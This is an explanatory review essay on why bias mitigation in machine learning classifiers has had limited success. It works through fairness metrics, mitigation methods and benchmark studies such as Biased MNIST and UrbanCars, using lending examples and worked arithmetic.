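# Why bias mitigation in machine learning has had limited success, and why biasing factors are hard to identify

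## What are bias, bias mitigation and a biasing factor?

Machine learning builds predictive models from records of past cases instead of from rules a programmer writes. Banks use such models to screen loan applicants, and many US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model is biased when its decisions or errors differ systematically with some attribute of the cases, for instance when it rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Bias mitigation is the attempt to reduce such differences by changing the data, the training or the outputs. Research on it has grown quickly. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted 341 publications on models that classify tabular data alone.

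A common view is that bias mitigation has achieved little, mainly because developers cannot tell which features of their data produce the bias and so correct the wrong thing or only part of it. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) links the difficulty of mitigation to a poor understanding of root causes, and lists over forty places where bias can enter, from the literature review to the publication of results. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), which deals with language software, makes the narrower point that developers often have to know which inputs a bias affects before they can correct it effectively. Practitioners seem to agree that causes matter. In the interviews for *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), nine of eleven people wanted software that would uncover the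 causes of bias in training data, and six thought that knowing the causes could help them remove it. These interviews record the hopes of a small group and are not evidence that the approach works.

The view also contains two claims, that bias mitigation has had limited success and that biasing factors are hard to identify. The first could be true without the second, because even when everybody knows the cause of a bias, the remedy may be expensive or outside the developer's control.

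### Description and accusation

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that people use "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation. They prefer the older, neutral sense of deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. They cite US figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, but whether either deviation is wrong depends on a moral standard and on facts about how people enter the profession.

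The standards can also conflict. A health authority might deliberately train a model on unrepresentative data because the real distribution of care reflects a status quo that the authority wants to end. The model would then be biased by the statistical standard in order to meet the moral one. Whether a model is biased can also depend on where it is used. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out in *Algorithmic bias* that the same code for predicting student success could be biased at one university but not at another.

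The descriptive sense is more useful for judging whether mitigation works, because anyone can measure a difference before deciding whether it is unjust. Protected attributes introduce the moral judgement. These are characteristics, such as race, sex or nationality, on the basis of which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

A biasing factor is a feature, a label or a way of collecting data that *causes* the model's bias. For example, a lending model's decisions may differ by race because of short credit histories, which are then the biasing factor. Much of the disagreement about how hard biasing factors are to find comes from confusing the cause of a gap with the attribute used to measure it.

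### How bias gets into a loan model

A lender that trains a model on its old files to predict which applicants will default must first choose a target, because default can be defined in more than one way. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses data on FICO scores, a widely used US credit score. People in the data counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, the usual cutoff for prime-rate loans, the default rate by that definition was 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. A group whose members sometimes fall behind on a store card but always pay the mortgage will look much worse if the target counts any account than if it counts only the mortgage.

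Sampling can also introduce bias. The lender knows how a loan turned out only for the people who received one, which Fazelpour and Danks discuss as the selective labels problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that even a sample that mirrors the population exactly can contain too few members of a minority for reliable predictions about them.

Labels introduce bias when they record human judgement. If the lender trains the model on its loan officers' decisions rather than on who repaid, the model will imitate the officers. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) warned that models can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers in this way.

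Features can mislead in several ways. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of training data in which every borrower named Jamila happened to default, so the model gives the next Jamila a lower rating. A proxy is a permitted feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. A feature may also hold less information about some people than about others.

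Blattner and Nelson (2021) documented a real case of that last problem in *How Costly is Noise?*. They linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic records. To learn about rejected mortgage applicants, they looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less predictive for minority or low-income applicants, on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers. To find out whether the model or the data was at fault, they tried fitting a separate model to each group and giving the groups different weights in training. Neither narrowed the gap much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained roughly half of the gap.

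The case only partly supports the common view. As that view predicts, people who adjusted the scoring model would have been correcting the wrong thing. But finding the cause did not let the modeller fix it, because reweighting cannot supply information that the files lack. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half, and getting them requires changing what goes into credit reports.

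A model can disadvantage a group even when its data are accurate. The average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American, so a lending model that uses accurate data on both will tend to score Black applicants lower. If past discrimination produced the difference, the lender may compound that injustice by using the model. Whether the lender should then correct the model is a moral question that can't be settled by looking for errors in the data.

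### Measuring the gap

In this example, 1,100 people from two groups apply for loans. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. "Flagged" means that the model predicts the applicant will default and the lender refuses the loan.

| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 30 | 20 |

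This confusion matrix compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so demographic parity fails.

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be, in this case the people who would repay. It is 80 out of 800 in group A, or 10%, and 20 out of 50 in group B, or 40%. The false discovery rate starts from the people whom the model has flagged and asks how many of them would have repaid. That is 80 out of 200 in group A and 20 out of 50 in group B, which comes to 40% in both. So the lender can defend the model by one rate while a refused applicant attacks it by the other, and both have their sums right. (The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the false positive rate the denominator that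 belongs to the false discovery rate.)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires a model to flag people with the same true outcome at the same rate in both groups. This applies separately to would-be repayers and would-be defaulters. The model in the table flags 60% of defaulters in each group, but it flags repayers at different rates. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only for would-be repayers.

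Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also objected that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates, whereas equalized odds always permits one. But when default rates differ and the model is imperfect, equalized odds generally conflicts with equal false discovery rates, so no choice of measure satisfies everybody.

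### Three places to intervene

A developer can try to reduce bias before, during or after training. Of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 describe methods that change the training data, 212 the training procedure and 56 the outputs of a finished model. Some publications describe more than one of these types.

Reweighting is done before training. It leaves the records unchanged but makes some count more than others. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) describes a version with four weights, one for each combination of group and label. Each weight is usually the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If the lender's training files had the same proportions as the table, each repayer in group B would count about 1.55 times and each defaulter about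 0.45 times. In group A, the weights would be about 0.97 for repayers and 1.14 for defaulters. Both groups would then have the same weighted default rate, about 23%, so telling them apart would do less to improve the model's predictions.

*During training.* A model learns by minimizing a loss, a number that grows with its errors. A fairness penalty adds a second term, so that the model minimizes

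prediction error + λ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates),

where the false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. The developer picks λ. At zero the result is the standard model, the same model with no mitigation, which serves as the baseline in comparisons. As λ rises, training gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

After training, the lender can keep its score and give each group its own cutoff. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, and calculated the lender's profit under each rule as a share of the maximum possible with no fairness rule. One cutoff for everybody kept 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the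 group it could predict least well. It also required two cutoffs per group, with applicants who scored between them approved or rejected at random.

Separate cutoffs are simple and the arithmetic is sound, but the lender has to use race openly when it decides, which is an obstacle even if the causes of the bias are known. Blattner and Nelson note that US credit-scoring models typically may not use protected attributes as inputs.

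### Telling the method what to look for

All three examples are explicit methods, which means someone must specify which attribute is the source of bias, and the data must record that attribute for every case. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) argue in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* that this is often unrealistic, because it may be unclear which variables are relevant and some biases come to light only years later.

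Implicit methods try to infer a bias that nobody has specified. One of them, Learning from Failure, trains two networks. The first exaggerates whatever shortcut is easiest to learn, and the second gives extra weight to the cases that the first gets wrong. If the shortcut is "thin file means default", the heavily weighted cases will include people with thin files who repaid. The method relies on biases being easier to learn than the real signal, and where they aren't, the extra weight may go to cases that are merely difficult.

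Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of either kind. Shrestha and colleagues train models to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men make up 0.86% of the training images. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers therefore report unbiased accuracy, which is the average of the groups' accuracies, with every group weighted equally. Each group is one combination of correct label and biasing attribute, so the loan table has four groups. The model correctly classifies 90% of the repayers in group A and 60% of the people in each of the other three groups. Its ordinary accuracy is about 82%, and its unbiased accuracy is 67.5%.

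### What would count as success

A successful method has to shrink the gap on new data, not just on the records that the developer used to build it. Shrestha and colleagues report that researchers often choose a method's settings using data with the same make-up as the test set. Developers can't do this when they don't know who the future applicants will be.

The gap then has to stay small once the system is in use. Hort and colleagues caution that results on public datasets might not transfer to real applications. Lending has a further difficulty, because a group with little access to credit builds up less credit history, which makes its members harder to score later.

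Bias mitigation also must not simply move the harm from one group to another. Most of the methods that Waller and colleagues surveyed handle a single attribute with two values. A lender that used such a method to close the gap between men and women could widen the gap between older and younger applicants without noticing, because the method doesn't measure age.

The last requirement concerns how the gap closes. In the loan table, the lender could equalize the false positive rates by refusing 40% of the good applicants in group A as well. This would deny loans to another 240 creditworthy people and help nobody in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that many current fairness measures suffer from it. A milder form occurred in the credit-score experiment, where equalized odds made lending more cautious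 and left creditworthy applicants in every group slightly less likely to get a loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to a loss for the better-off group only when it brings no improvement for anyone else. They would replace the requirement of equality with a minimum, for example that the lender must approve at least 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. Group A in the table already meets that minimum, so the lender could comply only by approving more of the creditworthy applicants in group B.

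## How much do mitigation methods achieve when compared side by side?

A team that invents a mitigation method can test it on the data and fairness measure that make it look best. Comparisons that run many methods on the same data show less favorable results. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on 8 prediction tasks with 7 kinds of model. It repeated each combination 50 times and counted only statistically significant changes. Fairness improved in 46% of cases and predictive performance fell in 53%. Accuracy, the only performance measure in most earlier studies, fell in 66%.

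The results depended heavily on the choice of fairness measure. The gap in approval rates, which measures demographic parity, shrank in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates shrank in only 24%. In a quarter of the runs, fairness and performance both got worse. One likely reason is that many methods are designed to improve a single measure. For example, one post-processing method changes the model's least certain decisions in favor of the worse-off group. The version tuned for demographic parity worsened both accuracy and demographic parity in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6%.

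Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a smaller gap. To judge whether the exchange is worthwhile, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's decisions with the most common outcome. In the loan table above, most applicants would repay, so the baseline amounts to approving randomly chosen applicants. Applied to half of all decisions, it would cut the gap in false positive rates from 30 percentage points to 15, while accuracy would fall only from about 82% to 80%. A serious method should do better, but only 42% of runs did when performance was measured by accuracy and fairness by the average gap in true and false positive rates.

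Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together, came first most often. It gave the best trade-off in 30% of scenarios, ties included. That is a respectable result against 16 other methods, but a developer who always chose Fairway would usually miss a better option. The best choice also varied by task. Optimized Pre-processing came first in 77% of scenarios when the task was to predict reoffending and the protected attribute was sex, but it never came first in predicting income or credit risk.

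Reweighting, the simple method described earlier, took only 13% of first places, but it beat the random trick in 77% of runs, more than any other method. It still made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs.

### The standard datasets

All eight tasks come from five datasets that fairness researchers have used for years. Adult holds 1994 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers. The other two come from a Portuguese bank's marketing and a 2015 US survey of medical spending. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, point to known flaws in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, including contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes.

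German Credit is also very small, with only 1,000 borrowers. Chen and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, so the German Credit test set has 300 people, about 90 of them bad credit risks. They repeated the experiment 50 times, but each repetition reshuffled the same borrowers. The significance tests can therefore show that a result holds across different splits of this dataset, but not that it would hold for other borrowers.

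Most fairness papers also test on few datasets. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 90% used three or fewer. They wanted to test deployed systems, but companies and public bodies rarely release the code or data.

### FairGround

Simson and colleagues built FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, partly to find out how much the choice of data affects the results. The datasets range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million, but nearly 60% of them come from the United States. Most contain several protected attributes, and the researchers paired datasets with one attribute or a combination of two to create 136 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model that adds up weighted features, once without mitigation and once with each of seven mitigation methods. They repeated this for five random splits of the data, producing 5,440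 models in total.

They then subtracted the standard model's scores from those of each mitigated model, using two measures of performance and two of fairness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A large share of the differences were no bigger than 0.01, as when a fairness gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.29. Simson and colleagues regard these as scenarios where popular methods are ineffective. That seems right for the fairness scores, although in some scenarios the gap may have been small to begin with. For the performance scores, a change this small is good, because it means the method did little harm to predictions. Where the methods made a real difference, better fairness often came with worse predictions.

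This is compatible with the 46% improvement rate that Chen and colleagues found, because a difference can be statistically significant over 50 runs and still be too small to matter.

The rankings were unstable too. Learning Fair Representations, which rewrites each person's record to hide the protected attribute, tended to rank well, but its position varied widely between scenarios and it sometimes failed to produce a usable model. In the 2022 comparison, it improved fairness more often than any other method, in 71% of scenarios, but it also caused a large loss of performance in 89%. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model to predict well while revealing as little as possible about the protected attribute, ranked well in FairGround but often reduced performance sharply.

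Simson and colleagues also tested whether a dataset's properties could predict how well a method would do on it. For each method, they trained a second model to predict the method's effect in each scenario from statistics about the dataset, then checked which statistics this model relied on most. For effects on equalized odds, the most important statistic on average was how accurately the other features predict the protected attribute. For example, the methods behave differently when postcode, occupation and income together reveal an applicant's race than when they reveal little about it.

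There are plausible reasons for this. A method designed to hide race has more to remove when many features carry traces of it. A method that adjusts decisions by group must tell the groups apart, and Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a model with no access to group membership may be unable to infer it well enough to treat the groups differently. But an importance score only shows that a property helps with prediction, not whether high predictability makes a given method work better or worse, or whether it is the cause. For adversarial debiasing, the share of yes/no and whole-number columns in the dataset mattered more, which looks more like a technical quirk than a fact about bias.

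The finding is useful to developers who have recorded the protected attribute, because they can measure how predictable that attribute is before choosing a method, even if they don't know where the bias comes from. But the measurement doesn't show which feature is the biasing factor. Simson and colleagues call their experiments illustrative. To suit all seven methods, they reduced every protected attribute to two values, typically majority and minority, so a method that helped one ethnic minority at the expense of another could have appeared to have no effect.

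### Levelling down

All these comparisons score a method by the size of a gap between groups, which can also close through levelling down, where the better-off group is made worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this happens even if nobody intends it. A fairness measure such as equal opportunity requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set how high they should be. Developers then choose the most accurate of the models that satisfy it. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model's prediction is least certain, and both groups contain such cases. So the most accurate model that satisfies the measure usually raises one group's rate a little and lowers the other's a little.

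Their example is a system that screens for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The following numbers are invented. In each group, 100 patients will develop cancer, and the standard model flags 80 of those white patients and 60 of those Black patients. The next 25 Black patients in order of risk include 10 who will develop cancer, and the 50 after them include another 10. Among the flagged white patients, the 16 least certain cases also include 10 who will develop cancer.

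| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Flag 25 more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 5 |
| Flag 25 more Black patients and 16 fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 9 |
| Flag 75 more Black patients | 80 | 80 | 35 |

Flagging 25 more Black patients catches 10 more cancers and causes 15 false alarms, a net increase of 5 errors. A method that requires equality and otherwise maximizes accuracy will choose the third row, because it adds 9 errors rather than 35. But ten white patients lose a timely diagnosis, and no Black patient gains one. The second row is better for white patients, equally good for Black patients and more accurate overall, but the method rejects it because a gap of 10 percentage points remains.

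Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by running introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the Adult and German Credit datasets. In both, the gap between groups narrowed because the worse-off group did better and the better-off group did worse. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so a developer relying on them wouldn't notice the better-off group's loss. Some of IBM's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on the training data.

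Later evidence on tabular data is more favorable than earlier studies of image models, which found that fairness methods often made every group worse off ("levelling down"). In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in eight methods for tabular data and didn't find it. The worse-off group received favorable decisions significantly more often in 64% of cases and significantly less often in 3%. The better-off group received them less often in 52% and more often in 7%. With reweighting, the average share of favorable decisions rose from 34.8% to 38.5% in the worse-off group and fell from 48.9% to 44.6% in the better-off group, which closed more than half of the gap.

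The researchers call this pattern zero-sum, and reserve "levelling down" for cases where nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask whether the better-off group's loss was necessary, and a further experiment in the 2025 study suggests that often it wasn't. Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, a recent method, only to the worse-off group. That group kept its gains, the better-off group avoided its losses, and in 28 of 32 tasks accuracy was not significantly different from ordinary MirrorFair's. But in 16 tasks the gap in favorable decisions was significantly larger than under ordinary MirrorFair, so a comparison based only on gaps would have ranked the modified version lower in those tasks.

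A lender with a fixed budget can't approve more people in one group without approving fewer in another. And favorable decisions don't always benefit the people who receive them. Across the eight methods, unqualified members of the worse-off group also received more favorable decisions, and in lending, some of them would get loans they can't repay.

The 2025 study used the same five old datasets as the 2022 comparison, and both had the same lead author. Estimates of how often levelling down happens depend on the datasets used, although the argument about why it happens does not.

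### Fewer cases, worse cases?

A small average gap can hide extreme treatment of particular people. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by taking one person's record and changing only the protected attributes, such as race and sex, through every possible combination. Ideally the model's predicted probability would stay the same. The researchers divide the probability scale into 20 bands of five percentage points and count a case of discrimination when a person's predictions fall into two or more bands. Someone whose predictions fall into all 20 could get almost any score depending on their protected attributes.

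They then retrained the models, all neural networks, on the cases they had found and searched again. They reported in December 2025 that the retrained networks had fewer cases of discrimination, but that the worst case was often more severe.

Their own results for 18 networks support this only weakly. After retraining, the worst case was more severe in 6 networks, equally severe in 8 and milder in 4. Four of the networks with an equally severe worst case were already at the maximum of 20 bands and couldn't have got worse. The number of cases fell in 12 networks and rose in 6. Only 3 networks had both fewer cases and a more severe worst case, and in one of those the increase in severity was negligible. This combination is a real risk that average gaps would not reveal, but "often" overstates how frequently it occurred.

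Another remedy reduced the worst case in all 18 networks. The researchers added rules that stop the system from deciding about the kinds of people it treats most arbitrarily, which leaves those decisions to someone else. They devised both remedies themselves and tested them only on the Adult and bank marketing data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the standard methods in the larger comparisons.

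### Evidence that mitigation can be cheap

Several results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, retraining lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in every network. In the 2022 comparison, reweighting improved both fairness and performance in 27% of runs. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers image models and models that combine images with text. It reports that random alterations to the training images, a technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

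In the same benchmark, a well-tuned standard model could match or beat specialized methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Developers may therefore be able to reduce bias with little extra effort through ordinary good practice, but an apparent gain from a fairness method may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

Switching to language models has not solved the problem for tabular data. Developers can prompt a language model with past cases, chosen to encourage fair decisions, and ask it to classify a new one. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares this approach with conventional mitigation on real tabular datasets and finds that the conventional methods consistently do better.

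The most important contrary result concerns one of the oldest methods, which is to adjust a model's outputs after training, much as the lender did earlier when it gave each group its own cutoff. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks drawn from 6 datasets. They looked for the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates, where no other model does better on one without doing worse on the other. In every case, they could reach these trade-offs by adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model.

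This seems to conflict with the 2022 comparison, in which equalized-odds post-processing gave the best trade-off in only 4% of scenarios. Part of the reason is probably that Chen and colleagues applied each method to a fixed set of ordinary models, whereas Cruz and Hardt first searched for the most accurate model. A method looks better when paired with a stronger model, so a comparison that ignores the model's strength can overstate what the method achieves. Another difference is that Cruz and Hardt considered only equal error rates, and a model that does well by that measure may do badly by another.

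If Cruz and Hardt are right, much of the work on more elaborate methods has done little to improve this trade-off. Their result also weakens the idea that developers must find the biasing factor before they can reduce a bias. Adjusting the outputs requires an accurate model and a record of each person's group, and it works the same way whether the gap comes from a bad label, a thin credit file or something nobody has thought of. But it can't make the model better at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones within a group, and the legal obstacle to separate cutoffs remains.

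## What happens when the data contain several biases at once?

The tabular comparisons mostly examined one protected attribute at a time. Real data usually contain several biases, and a developer may have labels for only some of them. Shrestha and colleagues built a dataset to test mitigation methods under these conditions. They planted every bias themselves, so they had a complete list of them, which nobody has for a real dataset.

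The dataset, Biased MNIST, is named after MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others, and the task is to name the digit. Seven other features vary: the color of the background, the color and position of the digit, the shape and color of the distractors, and the pattern and color of a texture. Each feature has ten possible values, each paired with a different digit. In the training images, a feature takes the value paired with the digit 70% of the time and otherwise one of the other nine at random. For example, 70% of the 1s might be green and 70% of the 2s red. In the test images, every value is equally likely whatever the digit, so none of the seven features helps to identify it.

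A network can do well in training without learning what digits look like, because on average about five of the seven features point to the correct digit. If the features vary independently, all seven do so in about 8% of images, and only about one image in 4,600 has none that do.

Several explicit methods sort the training images into groups, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of labeled features. With k features labeled, each digit has 10^k possible groups, or ten million when all seven are labeled. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so almost all the groups must be empty.

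### How four of the methods work

Group upweighting resembles the reweighting described earlier but is simpler. The developer sorts the training images into groups by correct answer and labeled bias, then divides each image's loss by the number of images in its group. Every group then has the same total influence on training. In the celebrity photographs that Shrestha and colleagues also used, non-blond men outnumber blond men about 50 to 1, so each blond man counts about 50 times as much as each non-blond man. Like other explicit methods, upweighting needs a bias label for every training image.

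Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, needs the same labels but changes the weights as training goes on. It looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss on group g) ],

which means making the worst group's loss as small as possible. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, describe the usual procedure, which gives more weight in each batch of images to the groups with high losses. A small group that the model already handles well gets little extra weight, whereas upweighting would favor it anyway.

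Adversarial training, the explicit approach behind adversarial debiasing, adds a second classifier to the network. The network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. The main classifier uses this representation to predict the digit, and the second uses it to predict the labeled bias, such as the background color. The second classifier learns in the ordinary way, but the training procedure reverses the sign of its error signal before updating the part of the network that produces the representation. These updates push the representation to make the background color harder to predict.

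Learning from Failure, the implicit method introduced earlier, trains its first network with a loss that makes it rely more heavily on shortcuts. If s is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, an ordinary classifier minimizes −log s, while this one minimizes (1 − s^γ)/γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the developer. This multiplies each image's influence on training by s^γ. With γ = 0.7, an image that already gets a 90% probability keeps 93% of its normal influence, but an image at 10% keeps only 20%. The first network therefore learns mostly from images where the shortcut works, and the exceptions get extra weight in the second network's training. According to *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), most methods without group labels also train a biased model first and use its mistakes to find the minority groups.

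### One labeled bias, six hidden ones

The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent. For the explicit methods, the middle column shows the average of seven experiments, each with a different feature labeled. The standard model and Learning from Failure use no bias labels in training, so their scores on Biased MNIST don't change.

| | Celebrity photographs | Biased MNIST, one bias labeled | Biased MNIST, all seven labeled |
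|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 | 44.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial training | 79.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

The celebrity photographs have one labeled bias, gender, and only four groups. Group DRO raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0%, but lowered it on non-blond men from 99.3% to 91.2% and on non-blond women from 95.9% to 90.9%. Shrestha and colleagues interpret this trade-off as a sign that the methods shift predictions toward one answer instead of learning to recognize hair color better.

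On Biased MNIST, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between images where a feature matches the digit and images where it doesn't. Upweighting cut this gap to less than 5 percentage points for whichever feature they labeled. But when they labeled only the color of the digit, the gaps for the background, the textures and the distractors all grew slightly. Group DRO was less effective even on the labeled feature, reducing its gap by roughly a third at most, except for digit position, whose gap was small to begin with.

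This supports the view that mitigation fails because developers don't know all the biasing factors. But even for the labeled feature, the smaller gap was no real improvement, because accuracy fell for both groups (levelling down in the strict sense). With digit color labeled, upweighting lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 22.8% on images with the matching color and from 38.7% to 19.0% on the others.

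The results also depended heavily on which feature was labeled. A fifth method, RUBi, gives extra weight to images whose digit a second network can't guess from the labeled feature alone. It reached 49.5% with distractor color labeled, well above the standard model, but only 24.0% with digit color labeled. RUBi, upweighting and group DRO all did worst with digit color labeled, even though a developer might well have started with that feature because it had the largest gap in the standard model.

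Learning from Failure did much better. It reduced all six large gaps, to between 16 and 28 points, and accuracy rose both for images that matched each feature and for images that didn't. Biased MNIST fits the method's central assumption, because a background color is much easier to learn than the shape of a small digit among distractors. Hair color is probably about as easy to learn as gender, which may be why the method did worse than the standard model on the celebrity photographs.

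The seventh feature, position, had a gap of only about 7 points in the standard model. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network could hardly use position. When they added layers that gave it access to coordinates, the gap rose to between 11 and 26 points, depending on the method. So a feature can bias one model and be harmless to another trained on the same data, and a list of biasing factors made for the first may not fit the second.

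### All seven biases labeled

When all seven biases were labeled, group DRO fell to 16.6%, and adversarial training and RUBi fell to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Ignorance of the hidden biases therefore can't be the whole problem.

Shrestha and colleagues write that all the explicit methods scored below the standard model, but their detailed results show upweighting at 44.0%, two points above it. This probably isn't a sign of successful mitigation, because with so many groups, most images share theirs with very few others and get similar weights, which makes the method close to ordinary training. Its gaps were also close to the standard model's. For digit color, the gap was 33 points, compared with 36 for the standard model.

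These results count against the idea that identifying the biasing factors is enough. They are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the researchers tuned each explicit method with only distractor shape labeled and kept the same settings when they added more labels. Adversarial training scored 44.1% with that one label and 10.0% with two. A drop that sudden suggests that the settings no longer suited the task, and retuning might have prevented some of it.

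The researchers found a similar collapse on a more natural task, answering questions about photographs, such as what color a bag is. Nobody knows the full list of biases in this task, so they tried four ways of dividing the data into groups. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on common answers and its accuracy on rare ones. The standard model scored 44.8%. Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups, common and rare answers, but its score fell to 10.8% with 115 types of question, 28.6% with 1,833 possible answers and 19.4% with 133,328 combinations of question type and subject. The worst result came with 115 groups, so the number of groups can't be the only cause. Learning from Failure scored 45.1%, barely better than no mitigation. The researchers ran each of these experiments only once.

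### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and developers normally choose them by testing several versions on validation data, which they keep apart from the training data. If the validation data contain the same biases as the training data, this favors biased models. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect with an accuracy score whose weights they could vary:

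Acc(α) = Σ p^α × (group's accuracy) / Σ p^α,

where p is a group's share of the data and the sums run over all groups. With α = 0 every group counts equally, which is unbiased accuracy. With α = 1 each group counts in proportion to its size, and negative values favor small groups.

The choice of α can change which method ranks higher. On the celebrity photographs, the standard model scores about 95% and group DRO about 91% at α = 1, but at α = 0 group DRO scores 88.5% and the standard model 80.3%. A developer whose validation photographs resembled the training photographs would have rejected group DRO.

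Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method and selected the best at seven values of α. Accuracy on blond men varied most for upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, the explicit methods that had helped this group. Learning from Failure was also sensitive, and the researchers couldn't reproduce its published results on these photographs. With the recommended γ of 0.7, it reached 86% on blond men but did badly on everyone else. γ = 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy.

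In the comparison on Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues chose every method's settings by unbiased accuracy on validation data. Learning from Failure trained without bias labels, but a developer who didn't know the biases could not have chosen its settings this way.

### When fixing one bias strengthens another

In the Biased MNIST experiments, the hidden biases mostly stayed the same or grew slightly. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found much larger increases. The title refers to an arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

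They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each image shows a vehicle on a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant (city) or a cow (country). In the training set, the background and the object each match the vehicle in 95% of images. Both match in about 90%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

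The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the background, the object or both don't match the vehicle. Each drop is relative to accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data.

| | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labeled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
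| Group DRO, object labeled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labeled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labeling only the background more than doubled the accuracy drop from a mismatched object, and labeling only the object doubled the drop from a mismatched background. The other three explicit methods that Li and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. When both were labeled, all four methods reduced all three drops. One method, which trains a separate classifier for each group, cut every drop to about 2 points or less, but its accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. Complete labels can therefore work with two biases and eight groups, even though they failed with seven biases and millions of groups.

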